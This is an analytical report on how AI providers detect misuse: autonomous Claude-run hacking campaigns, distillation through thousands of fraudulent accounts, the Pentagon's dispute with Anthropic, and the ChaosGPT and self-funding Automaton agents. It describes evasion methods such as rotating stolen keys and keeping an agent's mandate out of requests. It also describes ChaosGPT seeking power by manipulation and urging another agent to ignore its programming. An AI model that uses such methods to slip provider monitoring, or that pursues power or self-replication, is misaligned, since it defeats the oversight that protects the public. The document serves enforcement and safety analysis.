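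Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold chained the steps and let Claude decide what to do next. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. The ATT&CK catalog has no entry for chaining, so they couldn't count how often other accounts did it. GTG-1002 was also a state-sponsored group that had broken into government agencies, which would raise its score for threat and for harm even if a person had typed every command.

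### Did hackers become more dangerous, or easier to catch?

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% could mean that criminals learned to do more with AI. Guru and colleagues favor this explanation, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection is a serious alternative explanation because of the timing. The study's second half began around September 2025, just after Anthropic had started building a new classifier because of GTG-2002. Anthropic expanded its detection again after finding GTG-1002 in September. If these changes mostly helped it catch serious attackers, their share of its bans would have risen even if the hackers hadn't changed.

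Suppose that 1,000 hackers use Claude in each half of the year, and 335 of them are medium risk or higher. If Anthropic catches both groups at the same rate, 33.5% of the banned accounts will be in the riskier group. If it becomes about 2.5 times as likely to catch the riskier hackers, with no change for the rest, the riskier group's share rises to 56%. Detection would have to improve a lot to have this effect, but that is not implausible for a company that had just rebuilt its detection around its worst cases.

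The score may have shifted too. It draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to them could affect it. It also depends on how much the model contributed, and Claude became more capable during the year. A hacker who sent the same requests in January as in the previous April might have received better help and therefore a higher score.

The way accounts were selected might also help to explain the 80% figure. The study included an account only if Anthropic knew enough about it, and a long Claude Code session leaves a fuller record than a few questions in a chat window.

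Some evidence points the other way. Hackers used Claude less for phishing and more for finding accounts inside networks they had already entered, which suggests they were using it later in their attacks. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, whereas one might expect it to rise if Anthropic were simply seeing more of what each account did. But a classifier that got better at spotting activity inside networks could explain the shift toward finding accounts without raising the median. The study therefore gives decent evidence that Anthropic was finding more dangerous hackers, and weaker evidence that more of them existed.

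### The hacking cases of September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing most of its hacking cases as operations in which AI carried out or coordinated the attack. None of them used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

GTG-20006 was a Russian-linked espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions, though Anthropic also says that a person made each targeting decision. The group stole government emails, drone technology designs, and, in North Africa, more than 300,000 national identity records.

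Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so this case has more outside support than GTG-1002 had. Anthropic doesn't say when the group started using Claude or how long the company took to notice, but the group had access to Claude for at least the several days it spent analyzing one stolen drone system.

Anthropic gives a little more detail about timing in the case of GTG-50014, criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. GTG-50014 broke into companies and stole their API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to a provider. It used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

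The criminals used the key for three weeks, which may differ from how long Anthropic took to detect them. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the activity, or whether the company, the key's owner or the criminals ended it.

A single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys. The activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with those of the real customers.

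Stolen API keys make usage policies harder to enforce. Anthropic's warnings depend on the activity of the whole account, so a large company's ordinary requests could hide a thief's. Identity checks would find nothing suspicious, because the account belongs to a legitimate business. Closing the account stops the thief from using it, but it also stops whatever the business was running, and the thief may have other keys.

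The table sets what Anthropic has published about timing beside the speed of the attacks.

| Case | What is known about timing | How quickly the attackers worked |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | No detection time given | At least 17 organizations potentially affected in about a month |
| GTG-1002 | Noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then ten days of investigation | One to four hours of agent work to find and exploit a weakness |
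| GTG-20006 | No detection time given | More than 20 organizations targeted over an unstated period |
| GTG-50014 | One stolen key in use for about three weeks | In one breach, about three hours from a stolen code to full control of a company's cloud systems |
| GTG-50029 | A month on stolen keys | 42 targets pursued by one person |

GTG-1002 is the only case with even an approximate detection time. The other cases suggest that a determined attacker can often continue for weeks, which may be an underestimate because duration can be measured only for operations that were discovered.

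### Detecting crime and detecting autonomy

All these agents were doing something that Anthropic plainly forbids. Breaking into a company's network violates the policy whether an agent acts alone or a person approves every command. The cases therefore show that Anthropic can detect some autonomous agents used for crime, but not that it can detect excessive autonomy itself.

A customer who used GTG-1002's scaffold to run online shops instead of attacking networks would break no rule, and a hacking classifier would have nothing to flag. The scaffold would still divide the work among many copies of Claude, send several requests a second, run for days and need a person for only a few decisions.

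The automation itself may have helped expose GTG-1002. Live Science reports that Anthropic's systems flagged patterns typical of automated chains of tasks, and Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is now developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps or change plans by themselves. But a provider could hardly ban customers on those signs alone, because ordinary coding agents routinely show them.

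Anthropic's investigators reconstructed GTG-1002's working methods in detail, including how many minutes people spent on approvals. So a provider can probably recognize a highly autonomous agent if it has the records and a reason to examine them. In the published hacking cases, that reason was always a suspected crime. Anthropic hasn't described a case in which it investigated a customer because an agent had no end point or was accumulating too much money.

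There is a good argument that providers should look for crime before autonomy. Anthropic says that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. A provider that looked for autonomy first would miss those break-ins and spend much of its time on harmless software projects.

The hardest case to classify comes from GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha and included two undergraduates. Along with its hacking, it ran thirteen unsupervised agents on a schedule to collect military publications, government contract notices and social media posts. Most of this material was public, but the agents bypassed websites' bot defenses, which Anthropic's rule on other platforms' terms may well forbid. Still, a market research firm could run very similar agents, and if the group had done nothing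 else, Anthropic might have had little reason to look at it.

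## Model copying and unauthorized agent software, 2026

Providers also enforce rules that protect their own business. In 2026, Anthropic acted against AI companies that trained their models on Claude's answers, and against subscribers who ran other developers' agent software on a flat monthly fee. The AI companies spread their work over thousands of accounts, so their cases show how well a provider can connect accounts set up to look unrelated.

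### What gave the copiers away

AI companies routinely use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. But customers need Anthropic's approval to distill Claude. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese lab has to hide its identity to get Claude's answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month, according to Just Security.

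Individual requests often looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as any consulting firm might. But Anthropic saw variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Besides their prompts, DeepSeek's accounts had payment methods in common and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. This links the accounts to each other but doesn't identify who ran them. To identify the labs, Anthropic relied on request metadata. It matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

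### Alibaba's 151 million exchanges

The largest case became public in June, when Reuters saw a letter that Anthropic had sent to two senators. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that in the letter Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

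In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million a day. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the two totals relate, and the periods overlap. Even if the September total includes every exchange in the letter, about 122 million others remain. If those all came after June 5, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day in June and July, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. That rate is possible, since it is below the reported peak, but it would mean the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic discovered it. Anthropic may instead have found more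 of the earlier traffic once it knew what to look for.

The September report covers seven Chinese labs, and for four of them Anthropic has published enough to estimate how busy a typical account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
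| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | Over 3 million | 273 | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

These averages assume every account was active for the whole period. Many probably weren't, so accounts sent more requests than this, on average, on the days they were in use. Still, a typical Moonshot account may have sent fewer requests in a day than a person who uses Claude for work.

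### Resellers and relayed customers

The labs mostly reached Claude through intermediaries that Chinese users call "transfer stations". These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or API keys, then route other people's requests through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

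Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a market for Claude in China that would exist without the labs, because students, professors and programmers there also want access. Some of them pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, dividing one subscription among several people, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. They also sell their customers' conversations to AI labs. When a provider demands proof of identity, some sellers forge it, and others travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass the check.

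A lab can buy records of Claude conversations without having its own Claude account. SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the traffic. Anthropic can ban a reseller's accounts, but labs keep the conversations they have already bought. OpenAI requires services that pass on access to get its approval, a rule aimed at the same kind of intermediary, but a reseller that uses false names is unlikely to ask for it.

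Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also acted as intermediaries, secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as their own, and collecting exchanges for training. One engineer thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model to build software for a Chinese state-owned company, but he was sending several companies' internal code and working passwords to Anthropic.

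A person can run an agent on Claude without knowing it. If Anthropic had found the engineer's agent breaking its usage policy, the only accounts it could have closed were Moonshot's fraudulent ones.

### What the bans achieved

Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic had written in February that whenever it banned one account in such networks, a new one took its place.

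The other labs that Anthropic named in February also returned. The February disclosure listed 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Moonshot's total was over 23 million between May and July, and DeepSeek's was over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Better detection could account for part of the increase, but the bans didn't end either campaign.

Account bans must have cost the labs something, since each replacement account needs an identity and a way to pay. But that cost is small for a company the size of Alibaba, and resellers spread it across many customers.

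Anthropic has therefore tried to make the answers less useful to copiers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover the original. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This limits customers' usual freedom to rewrite a conversation's history.

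Anthropic's cyber safeguards had the clearest success. They spoiled the results when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, and Zhipu gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

Anthropic also tries to identify the organization behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can remove the accounts together. It can require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

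### What the accused companies and their defenders said

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). None of the three labs accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

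On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies also said the companies avoided detection by using several cloud providers and aggregators that scramble data about users. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use.

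Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic also distills models, but that practice doesn't address the fake accounts, stolen cards or relayed customers.

Some researchers have raised a better objection, that outsiders have seen little proof. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that these researchers saw no evidence for American claims about how Moonshot had built the model. Anthropic's September report has far more detail, but readers still have to trust the attribution of a company that competes with these labs. The American advisory gives Anthropic's account some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on what Anthropic told them. I put more weight on the finding that the accounts were coordinated, which Anthropic could observe directly, than on the claims about what each lab did with the data.

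### OpenClaw and the flat-rate login

OpenClaw is a free agent program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, originally as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can start on a schedule to check for tasks. It doesn't include a model, so each user has to connect it to one.

API customers pay for each request based on the amount of text sent and received, while Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, up to $200 on the individual plans, for use up to a cap. Anthropic meant the subscription login for its own apps and for Claude Code. But other programs could use that login by identifying themselves as Claude Code, which let subscribers run OpenClaw or the open-source coding agent OpenCode on the flat fee.

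The saving could be large. An agent that wakes every half hour and sends 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) each time would cost 25 cents per wake at an API price of $5 per million tokens. That comes to $12 a day, or $360 a month, before counting anything the model writes. A person who chats with Claude a few times a day uses much less, and flat fees work only if most subscribers use about that little.

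Anthropic's consumer terms already forbade automated access without an API key or the company's permission. In January 2026, Anthropic began enforcing this by having its servers reject subscription logins from programs that imitated Claude Code. Its filters had also automatically banned some users' accounts, and Anthropic said it was reversing bans made in error. In February, it clarified in its documentation that subscribers could not use their logins in other companies' tools. On April 4, subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw and similar programs, though subscribers could still use these programs if they paid for the extra usage.

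Many developers were angry. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block hostile to customers. OpenCode's developers added support for OpenAI's subscriptions instead. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, said he had tried to talk Anthropic out of the April change but had only delayed it by a week.

Anthropic defended the change by citing capacity and said it had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude. Subscription terms change often, so the April arrangement may no longer apply.

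The rule concerned only how people accessed Claude and what they paid. An OpenClaw user could enter an API key, pay for each request, and run the same agent with the same tools and goal. Anthropic's objection to the login did not apply to the agent's goal, even if that goal was to make as much money as possible.

This kind of rule is also unusually easy to enforce, because software can check before the model answers whether a login comes from Claude Code. A provider can't check in the same way whether a qualified person reviewed a decision to reject a tenant.

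### Would a single agent leave such a trace?

Anthropic caught the labs because they needed to collect enormous amounts of similar text through many accounts. An open-ended maximizing agent doesn't need similar text in bulk or multiple accounts. Its owner can open one account in their own name and pay with their own card, so Anthropic has no other accounts to connect it to.

The volume wouldn't stand out either. The phone-case agent from earlier sends about 40 requests in a morning, more than the average Alibaba account sent in the spring. If its owner expanded to 200 shops, it would send 8,000 requests a day. That is a lot for one customer, but a legitimate retailer might send just as many, and Alibaba's peak was about 375 times higher.

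Such an agent does repeat itself, since it sends the same system prompt with every request and its scaffold may keep telling it to continue. But ordinary agents also repeat their system prompts, and one that checks a server for faults may run all day for years. Running a business involves many different tasks, so the agent's work would vary more than the labs' prompts did.

A provider may still be able to tell which scaffold an agent uses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified customers using Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic could presumably recognize OpenClaw in a similar way. But identifying the program would not reveal what the agent has been told to do, since one person may use OpenClaw to sort email while another tells it to get rich.

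The mandate would be the best clue if the scaffold sends it. A classifier could find "make as much money as you can, and never stop" in the system prompt of a single request. If the owner keeps the mandate out of the requests, the provider may see nothing unusual. Anthropic's September report describes a similar case, in which Claude played thousands of invented people on a network of dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The system prompt looked like ordinary roleplay, and the scheme to take users' money was "not visible from inside any exchange". Anthropic found the operation, but the operators had used many throwaway accounts, most of them linked to proxy networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. An owner with one honest account would not set off those checks.

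Linking accounts is also different from linking one agent's requests into a session. When Anthropic studied its customers' tool calls, it had no reliable way to link requests from customers' own scaffolds into sessions. The methods it used against the labs would be more useful after a ban. If Anthropic closed a maximizing agent's account and the owner came back under ten false names, the new accounts might share a payment method, a system prompt and a schedule, as DeepSeek's did.

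## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

In late 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its rule against the military using Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic refused, and the department labeled the company a risk to national security. The two sides were still in court in November 2026.

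### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive hacking, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

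In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive supported partly autonomous weapons and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense (Amodei, 2026). He objected that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets by themselves, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it had not accepted.

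Amodei's objection to surveillance was more a matter of principle. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to have AI weapons operating "without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. Lin describes no breach of either restriction. The two sides were arguing about who gets to set the limits.

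### The ultimatum and the designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential.

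About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on March 3 and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

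The department's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press and had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.

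Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued.

### Opposite rulings in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law at issue in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

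The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by 2–1 on September 25. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to justify the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

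Katsas's worry is reasonable when a model refuses a request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the restrictions in this dispute were contract terms, which can't make a model shut down. Even if Anthropic had deleted those terms, Claude might still have refused an order to fire.

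On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, also criticized the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain where they stand.

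The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, one designation remains in effect, while Lin's ruling blocks the other, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

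### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems.

The contract is less absolute. It permits all lawful purposes and prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't require human control where existing rules don't. The contract restricts high-stakes decisions in the same way. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* includes the condition when it describes the red line on weapons.

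OpenAI says later changes to the law can't loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons but gives no date in the clause about human control.

OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards would offer better protection than a usage policy alone. It wrote that other labs had removed guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on their usage policies. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It claimed this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines.

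OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. This is a good argument about a drone that has lost its connection, but a connected drone could in principle get its instructions from the cloud.

On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was the gap Amodei had described.

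In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a different description of the deal, as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic had been unable to agree, and told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

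Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* criticized Anthropic's conciliatory statement of March 5 as "corporate groveling". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records from a lawsuit to show how closely the military works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Whether a vendor should decide

The government argues that elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, should decide how the military uses lawful tools, not Amodei, whom voters can't remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it provides something essential but reserves control over its lawful uses.

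OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company's role is to inform such decisions rather than make them alone, and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

This is a strong argument for letting the department buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that the department could. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department, and he offered to help it switch providers. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The argument is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and Lin found that the law at issue did not authorize that.

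### How the policies treat governments now

Anthropic's public usage policy forbids weapons work, but it lets the company negotiate different restrictions with certain government customers to suit their "public mission and legal authorities", provided Anthropic judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't exclude any use from negotiation, so a government customer's limits on autonomous weapons depend on what Anthropic is willing to sign.

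Since November 20, OpenAI has prohibited national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses without its review and approval. Each approval covers only a particular partner and use, under conditions OpenAI sets. OpenAI stopped requiring a similar review for ordinary developers in 2022.

Approved customers must also follow the national security principles that OpenAI published in July. These rule out weapons that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but they don't require a human decision on every action.

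Suppose a commander authorizes a drone to attack missile launchers in one valley for six hours, and the drone chooses which launchers to hit. OpenAI might approve this after close scrutiny, because a person set the type of target, the area and the time limit. Anthropic would probably call the drone fully autonomous, because it selects and engages each target by itself.

### Could a provider notice a breach?

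Anthropic's part in a military deployment mostly ends once it has supplied the model. It can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

If the department connected Claude to a weapon that fired by itself, Anthropic would probably have to learn about it from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. It could then go to court, end the agreement or refuse to supply the next model, but the existing copy would keep working. Anthropic has far more power over the phone-case shop, because it can reject the shop's next request.

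Asking about military use was also risky for Anthropic, though a provider that can't see the traffic has little choice but to ask. In his memo, Michael treated questions from Anthropic's leadership about the use of Claude during military operations as evidence of hostility. He later said he was referring to an executive's comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude being used during military operations.

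OpenAI's arrangement should make breaches easier to detect, and the court record supports OpenAI's criticism of relying on a usage policy alone. Its classifiers can check requests in the cloud, and it could stop serving a customer that broke the contract. But if the department sends a photograph and asks which vehicle is a missile launcher, the request looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or a drone will fire based on it. OpenAI's cleared staff might know the difference if the department lets them see enough, though OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

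Michael had warned that a vendor could interfere with its model during an operation, but Anthropic had no way to do that. OpenAI may be closer to having that ability because it controls and updates its own safety software, though it hasn't said whether its classifiers can block a military request.

### What refusing cost

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the government's measures, if they remained in place, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

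The revenue estimate comes from Anthropic, which submitted it in a lawsuit where larger losses helped its case. Lin's injunction also limited the immediate damage. Parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's technology, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its restricted model.

The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic could refuse to let the department use Claude in an autonomous weapon, but it couldn't stop the department from building one with another company's model.

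## Agents given open-ended goals: ChaosGPT and self-funding agents

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. In February 2026, a developer released Automaton, an agent that must earn money to pay for its own computing and stops when the money runs out. Both are closer to an open-ended maximizing agent than the shops, chatbots and weapons in the earlier cases.

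### How ChaosGPT worked

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that programmers had started using only weeks before. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explains that the user gives Auto-GPT only a high-level goal, and the model plans and carries out the steps.

The user enters a name, a role and some goals for the agent. Auto-GPT sends these to the model with a list of commands the model can use. The model replies in a fixed format, with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan, and the next command, such as a Google search. Auto-GPT runs the command and calls the model again with the result.

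By default, the program waited for the user to approve each command. ChaosGPT's owner turned on continuous mode, a single setting that removed this step.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. It could browse the web, read and write files, run code and consult other GPT agents. Its owner posted a roughly 25-minute video of it at work.

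ChaosGPT's first plan, which Futurism quotes, was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and consider how to use the weapons later. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union detonated in 1961. ChaosGPT then tried to delegate some work to a second GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself.

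It next concluded that it needed more power before it could get such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people. It therefore posted on Twitter that humans were among the most selfish creatures in existence and "we must eliminate them". Twitter suspended the account, which followed only OpenAI's, on April 20. The Center for AI Safety wrote that tweeting about the bomb was the worst the agent could do.

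The step from "destroy humanity" to "get more power first" is weak evidence of instrumental convergence, because the owner had described the agent to the model as "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative", and the model may simply have been acting out that description. The agent also planned to manipulate people only within the law. None of its five goals required that, so the limit seems to have come from the model.

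### What OpenAI could have seen

OpenAI did not announce any action against ChaosGPT. The company may have privately warned the owner or closed the account, or decided that the project was a stunt. Under its February 2023 usage policy, OpenAI could ask a developer to make changes and could suspend an account for repeated or serious violations.

ChaosGPT should have been easy to detect. Auto-GPT includes the agent's role and goals in its prompts, so OpenAI's servers repeatedly received the words "destroy humanity". A novelist might send the same words, but a reviewer who saw them next to a list of working commands, or who watched the video, would have known this was not fiction.

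OpenAI's old review process might have stopped it too, because Auto-GPT could automatically run code the model wrote, which the rules under that process forbade. But OpenAI had dropped the last part of the process five months earlier, and a private experiment might have been exempt anyway.

After Twitter suspended its account, ChaosGPT lost its audience but could still use its model. That continued access mattered little in 2023, because the agent had no other way to influence anyone. The Center for AI Safety was more worried about later agents. It argued that once models are capable of severe harm, one person asking for it is enough. A provider would have to catch that person even if millions of other customers behaved well.

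### An agent that pays its own bills

Sigil Wen announced Automaton on X on February 17, 2026, according to CryptoRank. He argues that AI agents are limited more by permissions than by intelligence, since a person still has to log in or approve a payment before an agent can rent a server. Conway Research's project description, *Automaton*, promises an AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve" without needing a human.

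When someone starts an automaton, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet, an account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. The agent uses the wallet to identify itself to Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, and gets an API key. It then starts work on its mandate, a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It can run programs on a rented Linux machine, register web addresses, put services online and make payments. Between bursts of work, a separate process keeps checking the agent's balance.

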